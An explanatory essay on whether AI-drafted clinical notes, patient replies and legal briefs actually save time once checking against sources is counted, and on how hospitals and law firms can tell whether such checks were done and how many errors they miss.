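The clinicians who tested CARE's flags took about 11 minutes to review each summary, with or without the flags. Whether a draft that needs 11 minutes of review saves any time depends on how long the document would have taken to write:

time saved = time to write unaided − (time to read the draft + time to compare it with the source + time to correct it)

Suppose a doctor can type a note in six minutes. If she reads an AI draft in one minute and corrects it in two, she saves three minutes. If she also spends four minutes comparing the draft with the transcript, she takes one minute longer than if she had typed the note herself. If the tool needs a typed request, the time spent typing it and waiting for the answer counts too.

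The comparison is the easiest part to skip, and skipping it looks efficient. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) gives the example of two analysts who use AI for a brief that takes 90 minutes by hand. One checks the figures, corrects two and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft and finishes in six minutes, leaving both wrong figures in.

A claimed time saving can shrink greatly once review is counted. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) tested AI models on professional tasks from 44 occupations, and OpenAI announced that models could do them roughly 100 times faster than experts. But according to Lijo, an expert takes an average of 404 minutes to do one of these tasks and 109 minutes to review an AI's attempt, so even a flawless model would make the work less than four times faster. If half the attempts fail and the expert has to redo them, the average is 109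 + 202 = 311 minutes per task, which is only 1.3 times faster. Newer models fail less often, but the gain will stay below four times unless review gets quicker.

### Savings that leave out the comparison

Akhlaghi, Freeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, report that an AI scribe saved doctors at a Melbourne hospital 7.1 hours over 248 notes. They calculated this without timing anyone. They estimated that typing the finished notes would have taken 17.4 hours, then subtracted 0.7 hours for the software to produce the drafts, 3.1 hours to read them at 238 words a minute and 6.5 hours to edit them. They allowed no time for looking at the transcript.

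The time saved is about 1.7 minutes a note. A doctor could read about 410 words of transcript in that time, or less than three minutes of conversation, so reading the transcript of any longer consultation would have used up the time saved. The drafts did omit some information from the consultations. The doctors made 872 additions, and an automated comparison found 722 of them (83%) already in the transcripts.

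Some studies don't measure the time to write unaided either. In *Evaluating Patient and Professional Satisfaction and Documentation Time Reduction*, a primary care study, revising the AI note took 15.2% of the consultation's length. The researchers compared this with an estimate that doctors spend 30% to 35% of a consultation at the keyboard. They based the estimate partly on other studies because they had to discard more than 80% of their control group's recordings.

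*Retrospective Comparative Analysis of Prostate Cancer In-Basket Messages* (2024) projected that AI drafts would save nurses at Mayo Clinic almost 87 hours a day in total. The projection multiplied staff estimates of 5.2 minutes saved per message by an assumed 1,000 requests for medical advice a day. It allowed 1.19 minutes to review each message, which leaves little time to open the patient's record.

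### Scribes and discharge documents

Measured savings from scribes tend to be small. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes Using Ambient Listening*, a rapid review, describes a study of 3,442 physicians. Time in notes fell from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes per encounter for scribe users, but it also fell from 5.0 to 4.7 for physicians without a scribe. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* reports on 164 clinicians in a network of emergency departments who wrote some notes with AI and some without. Their median editing time was 19.2 minutes with AI and 18.4 without, which was not a significant difference.

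*Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* found that an AI scribe cut typing from 329 seconds to 99 in simulated primary care visits. Doctors spent longer on the note after the conversation ended (209 seconds, up from 155), though this increase could be due to chance. The study found no significant difference in the total length of the encounter.

Doctors may also feel that they have saved more time than they have. For ten weeks in 2025, 11 hospital doctors at Stanford received AI-drafted discharge summaries every morning. Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* reports that they thought the drafts saved them more than ten minutes a summary, but the record system's logs showed three minutes at best. Epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026) reports that only five of seven physicians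 got faster and that the overall difference was not statistically significant. The researchers think that checking and revising a draft felt like less effort than writing from scratch. That relief may be worth having, and burnout scores did fall, but a hospital can't use it to estimate the time saved.

The Stanford doctors gave feedback on 100 of the drafts. They reported missing information in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and invented details in two. Some of the missing information was about events that happened after the software wrote the draft overnight, and some was in laboratory and pathology data outside the notes. The tool linked every statement to its source note, but those links could not show what was missing.

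Zhang and colleagues concluded from their 24 chronic-disease reports that review took about as long as writing, but they relied on a questionnaire and did not time the work. The three physicians rated the time and effort saved at 4.79 out of 10 on average, where 5 represented their usual practice of 15 minutes or more per report. Their individual averages ranged from 4.00 to 5.38. If these physicians overestimated their savings as the Stanford doctors did, the drafts may have slowed them down.

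A randomised trial gives firmer evidence because it timed doctors working with and without AI drafts. In *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* (Takayama, Sado and colleagues, 2026), 17 eye doctors in Kyoto wrote a discharge summary and then a referral for each of six simulated patients. Eight edited AI drafts and nine wrote their own text in a template. The doctors with AI drafts were 59 seconds faster on the summaries and 53 seconds slower on the referrals. Neither difference was statistically significant in the main analysis, and the two almost cancel out for each patient.

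Without AI, these doctors took about seven and a half minutes to write a summary and under three to write a referral. Reading and correcting a draft can easily take three minutes, so there is very little time to save on a referral. Takayama and colleagues offer another explanation, that referrals vary more and fit a fixed template less well.

### Replies to patients

Studies have found mixed results on whether AI-drafted replies to patients' messages save time. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed system logs for 75 professionals at a New York health system and found that drafts cut the time to answer a message by 6.76%. That is about 20 seconds, according to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*.

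Staff used the drafts only 19.4% of the time, and the software wrote one for every message, including the 80% that nobody answered. The researchers estimated that reading the draft as well as the message adds 135% to the reading time. If staff look at four unused drafts for every one they use, and each look takes five seconds, they lose the 20 seconds that the used draft saved.

In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) estimated how much editing AI drafts would need, not how long it would take. They counted what someone would have to add to or delete from each draft to match the content of a clinician's reply. In one test of three small models with minimal instructions, the drafts contained 26% of the content of the clinicians' replies, and only 7% of the drafts' content matched anything in those replies. According to Dartmouth's account of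 the study, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, physicians may spend more time editing drafts than they would have spent writing.

This method probably overestimates the work, because a doctor may be happy to send a good reply that a colleague would have written differently. Tim Burdick, one of the researchers, says doctors he works with save about 25% of their time on shorter messages. He guesses that a draft helps substantially only if they need to edit less than 30% of it. The team has not yet measured how long editing takes.

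The New York and Dartmouth results are compatible. Staff in New York could ignore bad drafts, so the 20 seconds probably come mostly from good ones, while the Dartmouth team scored every draft. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, with similarly mixed results. Time savings were inconsistent, but many clinicians felt less burdened.

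Reply time is also a poor measure of how well a doctor checked the draft. The physicians who missed two-thirds of the flawed drafts in the earlier patient-message study might have seemed efficient if judged only by their speed.

### Searching a record with linked sources

The clearest time saving comes from a task that is mostly searching. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, Gao, Balu and colleagues tested a tool built at Duke University's health system that answers questions about a patient's record and links each claim to its source. Twenty clinical staff each completed ten tasks, such as preparing a patient's case for a meeting of cancer specialists, five with the tool and five with the ordinary record system.

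Tasks took an average of 9.67 minutes without the tool and 6.03 minutes with it, a reduction of 37.6%. The 6.03 minutes include typing the request, waiting for the answer and verifying it. Senior physicians who didn't know which method the staff had used rated the work done with the tool no worse for accuracy and 0.84 points higher, out of ten, for completeness.

The links probably explain much of the difference from Kyoto. Someone filling in a form from a long record has to find each fact anyway, and a link leads straight to it. A doctor who has just seen a patient has little to search for. For that doctor, the draft mainly saves typing, and checking it against the transcript is extra work.

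These figures depend on how carefully staff checked. Staff had instructions to verify their work in the tool or in the record, but they could have opened every link or only a few. They also rated their own performance slightly lower with the tool, perhaps because they felt less sure of facts they had not found themselves.

### An estimate for a day of consultations

A 15-minute consultation at 150 words a minute produces a transcript of 2,250 words. Reading it takes about nine minutes at 240 words a minute, which is close to the typical adult speed that Akhlaghi and colleagues used. A doctor with twenty consultations would need about three hours just to read the transcripts.

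Nobody seems to have timed doctors comparing whole transcripts with their notes, but researchers have timed editing and typing in simulations. O'Kane and colleagues report a mean of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note. The typing time comes from the primary care simulation described above.

| Task | Minutes per consultation | Hours for twenty |
|---|---|---|
| Read the whole transcript (estimated) | 9.4 | 3.1 |
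| Edit the draft (measured) | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Read the transcript and edit the draft | 13.9 | 4.6 |
| Type the note without AI (measured) | 5.5 | 1.8 |

This kind of check would take almost as long as the consultation and about two and a half times as long as typing the note. The scribe users who spent 4.8 minutes in their notes can't have been reading whole transcripts in that time. The comparison with typing is a little unfair to the AI draft, because doctors don't check typed notes against a transcript either.

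### An estimate for a brief

Suppose a checker has a brief with 40 citations and needs, for each one, two minutes to confirm that the decision exists and the quotation is accurate, and ten minutes to read enough of the decision to judge whether it supports the claim.

- Existence and wording: 40 × 2 = 80 minutes
- Support: 40 × 10 = 400 minutes
- Total: 480 minutes, or eight hours

This estimate leaves out the search for later decisions and missing authority. Ten minutes may be generous for a familiar case and far too little for a long decision on an unfamiliar subject. If the average were five minutes, the total would be four hours and 40 minutes. The estimate still shows why lawyers tend to stop after the quick questions. Most of the work is reading, so someone who only confirms existence and wording finishes in an hour and 20 minutes, and software can shorten that check further.

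Measured times for cite checks are hard to find. The nearest legal figure comes from the Home Office, which timed officials reviewing interview transcripts, not checking the summaries. In *The Verification-Value Paradox*, Yuvaraj (2025) questions whether AI saves lawyers much time. He suggests in the University of Auckland's *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025) that any gain in efficiency brings a correspondingly greater burden of verification, so the tools will often add negligible value. In Slaw's reply, *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a legal practitioner objects that the paper has no new evidence and that lawyers can use AI for the parts of a file where it helps.

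A lawyer who researches a brief properly reads the important decisions before citing them, so much of the 400 minutes would have been part of the job even without AI. The AI saves her some searching and drafting, but it doesn't save any reading time unless she skips the reading.

### What each shortcut leaves unchecked

| Shortcut | What it saves | What it leaves unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Following links to the source | Searching for the passage behind each statement | Facts missing from the draft, and later entries that reverse the linked one |
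| Checking only high-risk facts | Most of the reading | Errors in the other statements, and important facts that are not on the list |
| Checking only what software flags | Most of the reading | Every error the software misses |

Links and a list of high-risk facts work well together because the list can reveal some omissions that links can't. Suppose a doctor lists ten facts from memory and spends 20 seconds looking for each one in the draft and, where necessary, the transcript. That takes just over three minutes. Following links for 15 statements at ten seconds each takes another two and a half. The total is just under six minutes, about as long as it takes to type a note. Corrections would take extra time, so this check saves no time over typing, but it is much faster than reading every transcript.

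Relying on flags alone is quicker but riskier because the software misses many omissions. False alarms also take up time. Gao and colleagues reviewed an automated checker's flags for five patients and found that 11 of the 17 were wrong, but a person had to go back to the record to find that out.

### When a partial check is worth doing

A partial check can be worthwhile even if it leaves some errors, because doctors' own notes contain errors too. In the Kyoto trial, experts gave the edited AI summaries 7.8 out of 10 on average, the doctors' own summaries 6.9 and the unedited drafts 6.0. A single expert scored all the documents for each case, so the exact scores may not be reliable, but the referrals ranked in the same order. Small and colleagues found that residents changed 31.5% of the text in AI-written hospital courses to bring them up to standard, and 44.8% in physician-written ones.

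So even if a ten-fact check misses some errors, the result may be better than the note the doctor would have written alone. But the quality scores behind this argument cover the whole document, so a clear and thorough note with one dangerous error may still score well.

To decide whether the time a tool saves justifies its extra errors, Lijo divides the minutes saved per document by the extra errors per document. A tool that saves 18 minutes per document and lets through three more errors in every hundred documents saves 600 minutes for each extra error (18 ÷ 0.03). It therefore saves time overall only if an average error takes less than ten hours to put right.

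The same arithmetic applies to reading transcripts. If perhaps one scribe note in twenty has an error that could seriously harm the patient, a doctor would find about one such error in three hours of reading. The extra reading adds little if the ten-fact check would have caught that error anyway. Otherwise, three hours is short compared with a patient's stay in hospital, and time is not the only measure of harm to the patient.

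A lawyer has much less room to check only some of the citations. The Ninth Circuit expects whoever files a brief to read the authorities cited in it, so checking only the ten most important of 40 would not be enough there. A lawyer who is short of time could cite fewer cases.

People who trust a tool too much may also cut a partial check to almost nothing. Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer that checked nine figures in each brief against company filings. When he told it that the drafts had a tenth as many errors as they did, it checked seven fewer figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when he gave it the true error rate. People may not behave the same way, but a doctor who has seen fifty good notes in a row has a similar reason to look less closely.

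A run of good notes is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. In one of Lijo's examples, finding an error takes five minutes and missing one loses ten hours, so checking is worthwhile unless fewer than about 0.85% of drafts are wrong. To be 95% confident that the error rate is that low, someone would have to check 352 drafts in full and find no errors.

Employers can also leave too little time for checking. The Stanford researchers warn, according to epocrates, that the benefit could disappear if hospitals respond by pressing doctors to see more patients. If a hospital books extra appointments because its doctors feel they save ten minutes on each summary, when the logs show three at most, the doctors will probably make up the difference by spending less time checking.

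## How to tell whether a check was done and what it missed

If a doctor gets busier and starts checking drafts less, her signed notes will look the same. A hospital or law firm can learn little from a signature about whether a draft was checked, because most rules on signing don't clearly require anyone to compare the draft with its source.

### What a signature certifies

In American federal courts, the main rule is Rule 11 of the *Rules of Civil Procedure*. It requires "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances" before a lawyer files a brief, but doesn't specify what the inquiry must include. Until 1993, the lawyer's signature also certified that he had read the brief, though not the decisions it cites. The drafting committee removed this as unnecessary because nobody could meet the other obligations without reading the brief. According to the committee's 1983 notes, what counts as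 reasonable may depend on how much time the signer had and whether he relied on another lawyer. A signer who accepted a colleague's cite check can therefore argue that he complied, although that argument has not worked well for lawyers who filed invented citations.

According to Robinson and colleagues, the American Bar Association's 2024 guidance on AI, Formal Opinion 512, requires lawyers to review AI output before submitting it to a court, which includes checking citations and correcting errors of fact and law. They can't do that properly without opening the sources. But the opinion accepts that a tool designed for legal work "may require less independent verification or review", particularly if the lawyer's experience with it gives a reasonable basis for relying on it. An article in the National Law Review calls this advice wrong. The objection is a good one, because a lawyer who never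 compared the tool's earlier answers with the court decisions doesn't know how accurate they were.

Since 15 June 2026, anyone who signs a filing in Florida's courts represents that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited" (Supreme Court of Florida, *In re Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515*, 2026). The signer must have read the filing, but the rule doesn't mention reading the authorities, so a lawyer who never opened them would still comply if the citations happened to be right. It is unclear whether "accurately cited" covers what a decision held or only its name, page and quoted words. The rule limits the promise of "good grounds" to the best of the signer's knowledge but puts no such limit on the promise about citations, so an honest mistake could break the rule. This gives lawyers a strong reason to compare citations with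 the original authorities.

The day after Florida's order, a federal magistrate judge suggested adding the same words to Rule 11 (Barksdale 2026, *Rules Suggestion*). The words would follow the rule's phrase about a reasonable inquiry, so a lawyer who checked sensibly but missed an error would have a better defence than in Florida. The Law Reporters expected the federal rules committee to consider the idea in October 2026 (*US Judge Urges Nationwide Rule to Curb Fake AI-generated Case Citations*). Rodriguez (2026), in *Harboring No Hallucinations*, examines whether Rule 11 deters invented citations and how to amend it.

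Some courts ask about the check itself. The Tenth Circuit's new rule requires lawyers and people representing themselves to certify that a human verified every cited authority and quotation, Henderson reports. From the start of 2027, the court can strike a filing or dismiss an appeal if the filer doesn't comply. Verifying a quotation means finding it in the original, so this rule and the Ninth Circuit's requirement that filers read their authorities come closest to requiring filers to compare a draft with its sources.

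The *Standing Order Regarding AI Certification*, issued by a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado, is looser. It requires everyone who helped draft a filing to certify that a human reviewed any AI-written language "for accuracy" and that the citations are to real authorities. Looking up the case names would satisfy the second requirement, and the first doesn't specify what the reviewer should compare the language with. Florida has barred its lower courts from requiring such certificates because each court had begun to ask for something different.

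NHS England's requirement of "a meaningful review", the nearest medical equivalent, also leaves the method to the clinician. *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes* (Sanmark, Vartiainen and colleagues, 2026) describes scribe software that enforces a review period before it transfers a note to the patient's record. That gives the clinician time to compare the note with the source, but she could spend it on other work.

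### What activity logs can show

The same study shows how hard it is to tell from a log whether someone checked a note. Sanmark and colleagues had editing data for 376,596 notes from Capio, a health care provider in Sweden. They set aside 138,196 notes with no recorded edits, which is 37% of the total, although they also give a figure of about 42%.

Follow-up conversations with users suggested at least three explanations. Some clinicians transferred the draft to the record unchanged. Others transferred it and then edited it in the record system, whose logs the researchers could not see. Others abandoned the draft and wrote their own note. Even when the draft was transferred unchanged, the clinician may have checked every line and found nothing wrong, or may not have read it at all.

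Capio could narrow this down by combining the scribe's data on which notes clinicians transfer with the record system's log. The researchers did not have the transfer data for individual notes. The combined data would identify the drafts that clinicians abandoned and those they edited later, but would not distinguish a correct note that somebody checked from one that nobody read.

The times for edited notes are little better as evidence. The median was 93 seconds, measured from the first edit to the last, including pauses, so leaving a draft half edited for an hour would add an hour. Reading before the first edit doesn't count, so a doctor who spent five minutes reading the transcript and then corrected one dose would seem to have finished in seconds. Editing also took 55% less time for telephone consultations than for visits in person, and about twice as long on mobile devices as on desktop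 computers. The fastest editors might therefore just be doctors who consult by telephone and edit on a desktop computer.

The study found that median editing time was about 84 seconds both in users' first two months and afterwards, and that the share of unedited notes barely changed. A steady fall in editing might have suggested that clinicians were becoming careless. Nobody assessed whether the notes were accurate, so it isn't clear whether the clinicians edited enough in either period. Three of the six authors worked for the company that makes the scribe, though the one who led the analysis did not.

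The number of edits has a similar weakness, since many edits concern style. A log of the source pages someone opened is more useful, especially when it shows that pages were not opened. If a brief quotes 40 decisions and the firm's database account shows that nobody opened 25 of them, a supervisor should ask how the checker compared those quotations with the originals. The checker may have used printed copies. An opened page is weaker evidence that a check took place, because the checker may have looked only at the case name.

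### A signed citation table

The best record of a check is one that the checker can't easily produce without doing the work. For a brief, this could be a table that lists, for each citation, the brief's statement, the page of the decision, the exact words that support the statement, and the checker's name and the date. In the invented bakery brief, the checker would have to copy out "may withhold part of the rent" beside the claim that a tenant may withhold the rent, and would probably notice the difference.

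The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of California's *Using Generative Artificial Intelligence in Filings* (2025) introduces a form for disclosing and certifying AI use, but a signature on it doesn't show what the checker compared. Robinson and colleagues advise firms to have lawyers attest periodically that they are using AI properly, which is even weaker evidence that any particular brief was checked. With a citation table, the lawyer who signed the brief in *Leiske v. Kidd* could have picked five rows and opened the decisions himself.

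He would still need to do that, because an AI tool could fill in the table too. Some lawyers may also worry about creating a document that their opponents could demand. The notes to Rule 11 say that lawyers don't have to disclose privileged communications or work product to justify a signature, and that a judge can inspect such material privately.

### Planting known errors

A good trace shows that somebody did a check, but not how many errors the check missed. One way to estimate this is to plant errors in test drafts and count how many the reviewer catches. Suppose a reviewer catches one third of the planted errors and also reports ten real ones. If the real errors are about as hard to find as the planted ones, then

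- total real errors = 10 ÷ (1/3) = 30
- errors still in the drafts = 30 − 10 = 20.

A small test gives only a rough answer. If the reviewer caught 4 of 12 planted errors, the true catch rate could reasonably be from about 14% to 61%, which would leave between 6 and 62 errors undetected. Catching 40 of 120 would narrow the number undetected to between 14 and 29. Omissions and fabrications need separate catch rates because they take different checks to find.

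The planted errors also have to be real errors. A publisher of trade directories put small mistakes into its listings so that it could recognise copies, and in 1986 it sued a competitor whose directory seemed to contain ten of them. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Business Guides, Inc. v. Chromatic Communications Enterprises, Inc.* (1991) describes how a law clerk spent an hour telephoning the businesses and learned that nine of the ten listings were correct. An employee had compiled the list of planted mistakes by comparing the directory with the businesses' questionnaires, without realising that proofreaders had corrected mistakes in some of the questionnaires.

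A hospital could make the same mistake by treating an imperfect transcript as the truth. It could also delete an allergy from one section of a note to plant an error, but overlook a second mention elsewhere. Before the test, someone other than the person who planted the errors should confirm each one against the source.

Nobody should plant errors in a live record to test reviewers. If a doctor misses a false penicillin allergy, a colleague may act on it, and a planted citation that a lawyer misses could end up before a judge. Using old cases in a test system that can't file anything is safer, although reviewers who know they are being tested will probably check more carefully than usual. Mixing test drafts into the ordinary queue would give a more realistic result, but this is acceptable only if the software reliably keeps them out of the record and somebody tells the reviewer afterwards.

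### Two independent checks

A second method uses only the errors already in the draft. Two people check it against the source without seeing each other's findings. Suppose the first finds 12 errors, the second finds 10, and 4 of these are the same. The second person found 4 of the first person's 12, or one third, which suggests that the second person's 10 are about a third of all the errors:

- estimated total = 12 × 10 ÷ 4 = 30
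- found by at least one person = 12 + 10 − 4 = 18
- found by neither = 30 − 18 = 12.

This works only if the errors one person finds are no more likely than the others to be found by the second person. In practice, both tend to find the obvious errors and miss the plausible ones, which makes the estimate too low. If the draft contained another 15 errors that neither person would question, the estimate would still be 30, although the true total would be 45. Two checks by the same software are likely to miss even more of the same errors.

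The estimate can also be too high. If one person looks mainly for fabrications and the other for omissions, they will share few findings even if each does the job well. False alarms have the same effect, so someone has to confirm each finding before counting it. The estimate also changes a lot with small differences in the number of shared errors. It would be 40 with three shared errors and 24 with five. Combining the counts from many similar drafts is therefore better than relying on one.

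### Auditing a random sample

A hospital can also compare a random sample of signed notes with their sources, but finding no errors in the sample does not rule out errors in the other notes. If 5% of all notes had an error, the chance of finding none in a random sample of 60 would be 0.95^60, or about 4.6%. As a rule of thumb, the highest plausible error rate after a sample with no errors is three divided by the number of notes checked, which is 5% for 60 notes. The reading times below use the earlier estimate of 9.4 minutes for the transcript of a 15-minute consultation.

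| Notes audited, no errors found | True rate could still be about | Hours to read the transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 4.7 |
| 60 | 5% | 9.4 |
| 300 | 1% | 47 |

These limits hold only if the auditor finds every error. If the auditor notices only half of the flawed notes, the true rate of flawed notes could still be nearly 10% after a clean sample of 60. If about a third of a scribe's drafts contain a clear error, 60 drafts should include about 20 flawed ones. If the auditor then finds none in the signed notes, either the doctors corrected nearly all of them, this scribe was unusually accurate, or the auditor did not look properly.

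To measure how many errors doctors miss, an auditor needs the original draft as well as the signed note and the source. If 20 drafts each had one error and 12 of those errors are still in the signed notes, the doctors missed 60% of them. Without the drafts, the auditor would find the 12 errors but could not tell whether the doctors had corrected 8 others or none.

Briefs are easier to audit than consultation notes because the court decisions they cite remain available for years. A consultation may leave no record to check the note against. Capio's scribe, for example, never stores the audio, and Capio tells patients this. A hospital that wants to audit its notes has to keep a random sample of recordings for a few weeks, tell patients about it and restrict who can listen. It should not tell doctors in advance which recordings it is keeping, since they might check those notes more carefully.

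### Agreeing on what counts as an error

Each of these counts depends on how strict the reviewers are, as did the counts in the audits of scribe notes. A hospital could make its notes seem several times better just by telling its reviewers to be less strict. In a double check, two reviewers with different standards will report few of the same errors, and the formula will then overestimate how many errors they both missed.

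Reviewers should write down their standard for counting omissions before they start, with examples of what counts and what doesn't. If they keep to it, a hospital can at least compare this year's omission rate with last year's, even if another hospital would have counted differently.
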